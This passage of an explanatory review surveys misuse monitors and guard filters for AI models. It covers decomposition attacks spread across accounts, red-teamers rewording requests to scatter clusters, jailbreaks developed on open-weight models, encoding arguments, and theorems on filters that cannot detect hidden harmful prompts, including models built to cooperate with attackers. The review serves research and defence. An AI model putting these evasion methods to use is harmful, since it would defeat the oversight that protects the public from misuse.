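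Magnet had a clearer advantage when the attacker flooded the history with 25 copies of one session. Its recall fell from 73% to 66%, while the simpler method's fell from 59% to 43%. But the test covered only phishing and a homemade incendiary weapon, and Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have broken down into components. Isak and Dressman also assumed that each attacker used a single account.

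### Linking accounts by what they ask

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped that assumption. Their monitor scores each request for suspicion and converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then adds the request to the nearest cluster of similar requests from all accounts. When a cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model examines the most suspicious ones together to judge whether they are parts of one attack. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

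The team tested the monitor with a program that divided hacking exercises among separate accounts. They hid its conversations among 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Harmless conversations refused | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 2.72% | 75.0% |
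| 10 | Across accounts | 2.35% to 3.09% | 81.1% to 87.2% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 1.47% | 55% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 1.47% | 65.8% |

Looking across accounts helped, but these false-positive rates are far too high for a large service. A rate of 1.47% would mean refusing 147,000 of every 10 million harmless conversations, probably too many for staff to review. Real attacks are presumably also much rarer than one conversation in 100, and the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

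Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They could see its scores and clusters, which made this test much harder than most tests of monitors. They found that rewording could scatter one attack over several clusters, so the team changed the monitor to compare each request with a set of related clusters. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt on different accounts. Brown and colleagues still conclude that an attacker who works hard to disguise the parts of an attack can hide some of the evidence.

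### When nothing links the accounts

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied an attacker who sends each part of a harmful project from a new account and combines the answers elsewhere. This is hard to stop because honest users ask for the same parts. Suppose a project needs four answers, and ten honest users also ask for each one. If the company can't tell the requests apart, then to be sure of stopping the project it must refuse one of the four answers to everyone who asks for it, including ten of the 40 honest users.

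Let D be the number of honest requests the company must refuse to be certain of stopping the project, and B the average number it is willing to refuse. The lowest attack success rate it can achieve is

1 − B/D

A company willing to refuse 1% of the 40 honest requests has B = 0.4 and D = 10, so the attack succeeds at least 96% of the time. If everyone can retry a refused request once, this rises to about 98%.

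A new account can itself be a sign of an attack. If honest users ask from established accounts and the attacker from new ones, an ideal monitor could stop every attack in the study's dataset while refusing about 0.8% of the honest requests. But this worked only against an attacker who never retried. The attacker succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts at each part, and 92% of the time with sixteen.

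Sun and colleagues also tested ten monitoring policies on programming tasks for cyberattacks, split into parts. Each policy could refuse at most 1% of honest requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On unfamiliar tasks whose parts honest users also often requested, every policy within these limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. One policy, adapted from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' clustering method, blocked nothing within these limits.

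The two results differ mainly because the tests used different honest traffic. In the clustering test, the parts of an attack resembled one another more than they resembled ordinary work. Sun and colleagues removed that clue by matching every part with honest messages that looked the same, which makes their test close to a worst case. Real traffic probably falls between the two. Sun and colleagues argue that a company must use evidence from outside the text, such as verified identities, or make new accounts expensive.

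Resold access would weaken even that evidence, because the attacker would reach the model through someone else's account. A reseller's account can mix many customers' requests, so the provider may mistake hundreds of users for one busy user. Banning the account also punishes the reseller more than the attacker, who can buy access elsewhere.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

A monitor may detect an attack too late to stop it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on recorded conversations with AI agents. They checked whether the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harm. With a false-positive rate of up to 10%, most set-ups flagged 78% to 96% of the split-up attacks at some point, but only 14% to 50% within that period.

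Most of the mistimed alarms came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. Such early alarms risk flagging honest users, who make similar preparations. With most models, even the monitors designed to judge the agent's actions raised an alarm in 28% to 48% of conversations where the agent had refused the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues used fixed conversations, so an adaptive attacker could do better.

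Human review is slower still. When an injected instruction hijacked an agent, an alarm was typically useful for only two messages, and nobody can take back stolen data. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets and split the work into small tasks that looked defensive. According to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, Anthropic identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. By then, the attackers had already begun work on real targets.

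A ban also can't undo the discovery of a universal jailbreak. Some attackers may avoid the long run of flags by developing the attack on open-weight models, which they can run themselves without any company logging their use. McKenzie and colleagues' attack, prepared without access to the target pipeline, succeeded on a third of requests. The provider would see only the final attempts, perhaps too few to reach a limit of 50 flags.

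### What Anthropic and OpenAI store and enforce

Monitoring over weeks requires weeks of stored conversations. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation as a violation, the company keeps the conversation for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic overrode these agreements for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and now keeps all traffic to both models for 30 days. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* quotes the company's explanation that such models need safeguards that work "over a retained window of usage data".

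Retaining data for monitoring is a problem for hospitals, law firms and others with a duty of confidentiality. Pramod and colleagues call monitors a form of surveillance. Anthropic has since offered a compromise. Its *Covered Models* describes a scheme, planned to roll out in phases from autumn 2026, that will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Until then, eligible customers can use the Fable models for their own internal applications with no data retention.

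OpenAI keeps API data for up to 30 days, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, a record of the company's terms. Customers with "zero data retention" are an exception, and OpenAI's *Your data* confirms that their content is excluded from the abuse-monitoring logs. When OpenAI is highly confident that an end user has broken its rules, it can block that user's safety identifier from its models. The block depends partly on how well developers check their own customers, because a blocked user could open a new account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns developers to prevent this, and says that repeated violations can lead to the whole organisation losing access.

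Anthropic reports banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (January 2026 edition) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (July 2026 edition). The nearly eightfold rise between the last two periods could reflect more misuse, better detection or stricter enforcement. Anthropic doesn't break down the totals by reason, and they include bans for breaking the rules on which countries may use the service.

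In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals and 0.4% of the number of bans. Most banned users didn't appeal, so the share of bans that were mistakes may be higher than 0.4%.

Very little public evidence shows whether these systems work. The ban totals don't show how many attackers went unnoticed, how long the banned ones operated before they were caught, or how many returned under new names. OpenAI's guides describe its penalties but give no detection rates. Researchers have measured their monitors' detection rates, but only on simulated users and traffic. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues noted in 2025 that even the paper on Clio, an Anthropic system that groups millions of conversation excerpts to find coordinated abuse, included no quantitative evaluation.

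## Are there limits in principle to what a filter can detect?

Known proofs show that no filter can enforce every policy perfectly, and that a filter much weaker than the model it guards can fail completely for some models. They don't show that a particular filter must fail often, or that getting past it must take little effort.

### Judging a program by what it does

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, distinguish rules about wording from rules about meaning. A filter can enforce a ban on certain slurs by searching for them. Most guards try to enforce rules about meaning, such as a ban on helping with crime.

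Their first argument is about target models that write computer programs, and it assumes that the policy forbids programs for what they do when run and that the filter must classify every possible program correctly. Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, rules out such a filter. For any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has that behaviour.

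Suppose a program carries out a long calculation and then deletes the user's files. It does harm only if the calculation ends, and no algorithm can decide for every calculation whether it will end.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and text length. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* states the boundary more exactly. If a target model can produce every possible text, an error-free guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text is permitted. If no algorithm can, every guard misclassifies infinitely many texts, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

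If the output has a maximum length, the forbidden texts form a finite list, so a perfect guard exists in principle. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) likewise states that exact evaluation is possible for restricted models with fixed-length inputs. Nobody could write out the list of forbidden texts, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. A shorter rule might identify the same texts, but no general method can produce a correct rule for every length.

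Infinitely many errors can still be rare in practice. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* shows that, for any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as the operator likes. This guard passes only a finite set of permitted texts that covers nearly all ordinary use. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to build it.

### A harmless text that could be a code

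The second argument in *LLM Censorship* also covers texts of limited length. It has three premises:

- A forbidden text is still forbidden after someone rewrites it in a code that the user can reverse.
- The target model can apply any code that the user describes.
- The filter sees only the response and doesn't know which codes the user knows.

Let x be any permitted response and y any forbidden text of allowed length. Some reversible code g turns y into x. The filter can't detect whether the user knows g and will use it to recover y, so by the first premise it must block x. The same reasoning applies to every response, so the filter must block everything or nothing.

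This conclusion depends on treating a mere possibility as a reason to block. A guard that estimates probabilities can pass a cake recipe because the text is almost certainly just a recipe. Glukhov and colleagues also note that a real attacker usually doesn't know the permitted responses in advance, and so has to use a general-purpose code. Simple codes tend to produce odd-looking text, which a filter can block, though with some false alarms.

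The third premise fails for an exchange classifier, which checks prompts and responses together. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover such filters, though they expect them to face the problem of undecidable programs. Their paper also leaves out methods that read a model's internal activations.

### Permitted pieces of a forbidden whole

Even a filter that judged every single text correctly could miss a decomposition attack. Glukhov and colleagues write the forbidden whole, w, as

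w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a permitted piece and S is the way they fit together. In theory, any filter that allows at least two different responses can leak a whole forbidden text, because the choice between them can carry one bit of information at a time.

The main limitation is that the attacker has to know S. For example, any secret can be split into letters, but someone who knows how to arrange them already has the secret. The argument therefore matters most when the pieces contain expert knowledge and are easy to put together.

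In a later paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure harm by how much an attacker learns. If the attacker's confidence in a correct but forbidden answer rises from p₀ to p₁, the leak is

p₁ · ln(p₁ / p₀)

A rise from 10% to 90% leaks about 1.98 units, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% leaks only 0.02, because the attacker still has little idea of the answer.

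The paper then describes a defence with a guaranteed limit on the leak. It gives the real answer with probability t and otherwise an uninformative reply, where

t = the smaller of 1 and (permitted leak per question / worst possible leak per question)

Suppose a question can leak at most 0.5 units, and the provider wants to leak at most 0.1 units over ten questions. If the answers don't reinforce one another, each question can leak at most 0.01 units on average, so t is 2%. Honest users whose questions fall under this defence would get a real answer only one time in 50.

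Other defences may do better, but the paper proves that any defence with such a limit also restricts what honest users can learn. The restriction is tightest for people whose questions resemble the attacker's. This is a mathematical version of the problem biologists had with Claude Fable 5. The guarantee also requires the provider to know the worst possible leak, which would be very hard to calculate for a real model.

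### Filters much weaker than the model

A filter usually has to be smaller and faster than the model it protects, to limit cost and delay. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that this gap in computing power can make harmful prompts undetectable to the filter.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a certain number of successive steps to solve, however many processors work on them. Cryptographers widely believe they exist, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also requires a source of innocent prompts, G, that can produce many different ones.

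Let M be a target model that takes about t steps to produce a token. The theorem states that for every such M and G, there exist another model M′ and a source of adversarial prompts G′ with three properties:

1. Prompts from G′ make M′ respond almost exactly as M would respond to a plainly worded harmful prompt.
2. M′ and M behave identically on almost all prompts from G.
3. For every input filter F that runs in o(tᶜ) steps, the difference between Pr[F flags a prompt from G′] and Pr[F flags a prompt from G] is at most η.

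Here c is a constant between 0 and 1, and o(tᶜ) means that the filter's running time grows more slowly than tᶜ. The number η shrinks as the puzzles become more secure. If η is 0.1% and the filter wrongly flags 1% of innocent prompts, it catches at most 1.1% of the adversarial ones, barely more than the 1% it would catch by flagging prompts at random at the same rate.

The theorem shows that a vulnerable M′ exists, not that every model is vulnerable. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), goes further. Ball and colleagues concede that their M′ may behave in a contrived way, but note that attackers have exploited contrived-looking weaknesses before. In 2016, attackers used one such weakness in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain to steal more than $60 million. Because of the second property, ordinary testing would probably not distinguish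 M′ from M, which is a concern for anyone guarding a model supplied by someone they don't trust.

Quanta Magazine reports that researchers inspired by the theory used a much simpler attack to get past the filters of several commercial chatbots. The attack relied on the target model understanding something the filter couldn't, so a gap in ability can let an attack through even without advanced cryptography.

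### Which guards the theorem leaves out

The theorem involves a very large gap between the guard's running time and the model's. If t were 10¹² and c were ½, tᶜ would be 10⁶, a millionth of the model's running time. A guard that used 1% of the model's time would far exceed that. These numbers are only an illustration, since the theorem describes how running times grow and doesn't give a value for c. But Anthropic's first classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, so the theorem doesn't obviously apply to them. However, successive steps matter more than total computing, and a guard that gives its verdict in one pass takes far fewer steps than a model that reasons for thousands of tokens.

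Ball and colleagues set aside filters as powerful as the model. They argue that an operator with such a filter could train a trusted model to replace the untrusted one, and that if it didn't, it would still have to make the filter safe. This argument is less convincing for a company that generally trusts its model but wants a second check. A cascade can also make a powerful guard practical to run, though the theorem could still apply to a weak first stage.

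*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) gives a positive result for a pair of models in which one proposes answers and the other, a judge of similar complexity, accepts or rejects them. If each model reliably meets its own goal under attack, the pair meets both goals. The proof doesn't show how to build a judge that reliable, which is the hard part.

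The theorem also doesn't apply to activation probes, because it assumes a filter with no access to the target model's internals while the model runs. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires such access, so their result supports using probes. It doesn't show that probes will work, and attackers have fooled some of them in tests.

The theorem about input filters doesn't rule out output filters either. M′ gives almost the same harmful text that M would give to a plain request (the first property), so an output filter that recognises such text could block it. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for output filters. For every model M, there are a model M′ and a standard of harm under which M′ gives harmful responses that no efficient filter can distinguish from M's responses. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

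That theorem depends on a standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can access. Villa and colleagues point out that M′ and the standard effectively share a hidden channel that the filter can't read. The theorem is therefore most relevant when harm is hard to recognise, as in a long business plan that subtly disadvantages certain customers. It has little bearing on plainly written instructions for a weapon, and Ball and colleagues agree that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise.

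The input-filter result becomes much stronger if the model cooperates with the attacker. For instance, when the two share a secret key, some harmful prompts can get past every polynomial-time filter, including filters more powerful than the model. This requires a weaker assumption than time-lock puzzles, but someone must have built or altered the model to cooperate.

### Why spotting an attack is no shortcut

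A system might detect that an input has been manipulated and refuse it, without having to classify it correctly. Tramèr (2021) shows in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is not much easier than correct classification. The theorem concerns robust classification in general, not language models, and its examples are image classifiers.

Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most a distance ε. A robust detector must label the original image correctly, and must either reject or correctly label every altered version within ε. A robust classifier can't reject images, so it must label every altered version correctly. Tramèr proves that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2.

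The classifier receives an altered image x̂, at most ε/2 from x, and runs the detector on it. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses that label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an image x′ that the detector accepts. The search can always succeed, because x itself is close enough. For any x′ it finds,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

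where d is the distance between two images. The detector is robust up to ε, so its label for x′ must be correct. The same idea is familiar from error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search would usually take far too long to run, but Tramèr's result is still useful for checking claims about detectors, because the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and researchers know of no way to gain much robustness from extra computing alone. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, while the best existing classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke several of them.

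The theorem applies to guards only by analogy, because its proof requires a distance that obeys the inequality above, and there is no agreed measure of how far a disguised request is from the original. The theorem also doesn't show that detection is computationally hard. But it is a good reason to doubt that a detector for manipulated prompts can be highly robust when the harm classifier used alongside it is not.

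### Worst-case proofs and practical security

None of these theorems shows what resources an attack on a particular product would take, and real security often depends on that. They also don't measure how much useful help an attacker would get from a real model, and some disguises make the model's answers less accurate. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Ball and colleagues in arguing that monitoring can't reliably detect harm, but accepts that worst-case results about verification don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

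Experiments haven't settled how close real filters are to a theoretical limit. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tested simple filters with increasing amounts of computing. The rate of harmful output fell, then levelled off above zero for every model. But the paper identified harmful output by keywords, so some of what it counted may have been harmless. The filters were also too simple to show what a trained guard could do.

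A low average error rate is no guarantee of safety either. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* gives a lower bound on the expected damage from each use:

expected damage ≥ α · σ · λ

Here α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the least damage such an output does. If 100 of 10 million exchanges are attacks and each has a 5% chance of success, five will succeed on average, no matter how rarely the guard makes mistakes on ordinary traffic. The paper therefore recommends defining a policy by the error rate it tolerates for a specified kind of use and attacker.

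According to the same paper, a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a listed set of actions by an AI agent if it sees every action before it happens and can stop it. For example, it could stop an agent from making any bank transfer without judging the text that led the agent to try. Glukhov and colleagues similarly recommend access controls, which limit what a model can do with untrusted material. These methods don't help when the harm lies in the content of an answer, because the monitor would then have to judge the text.
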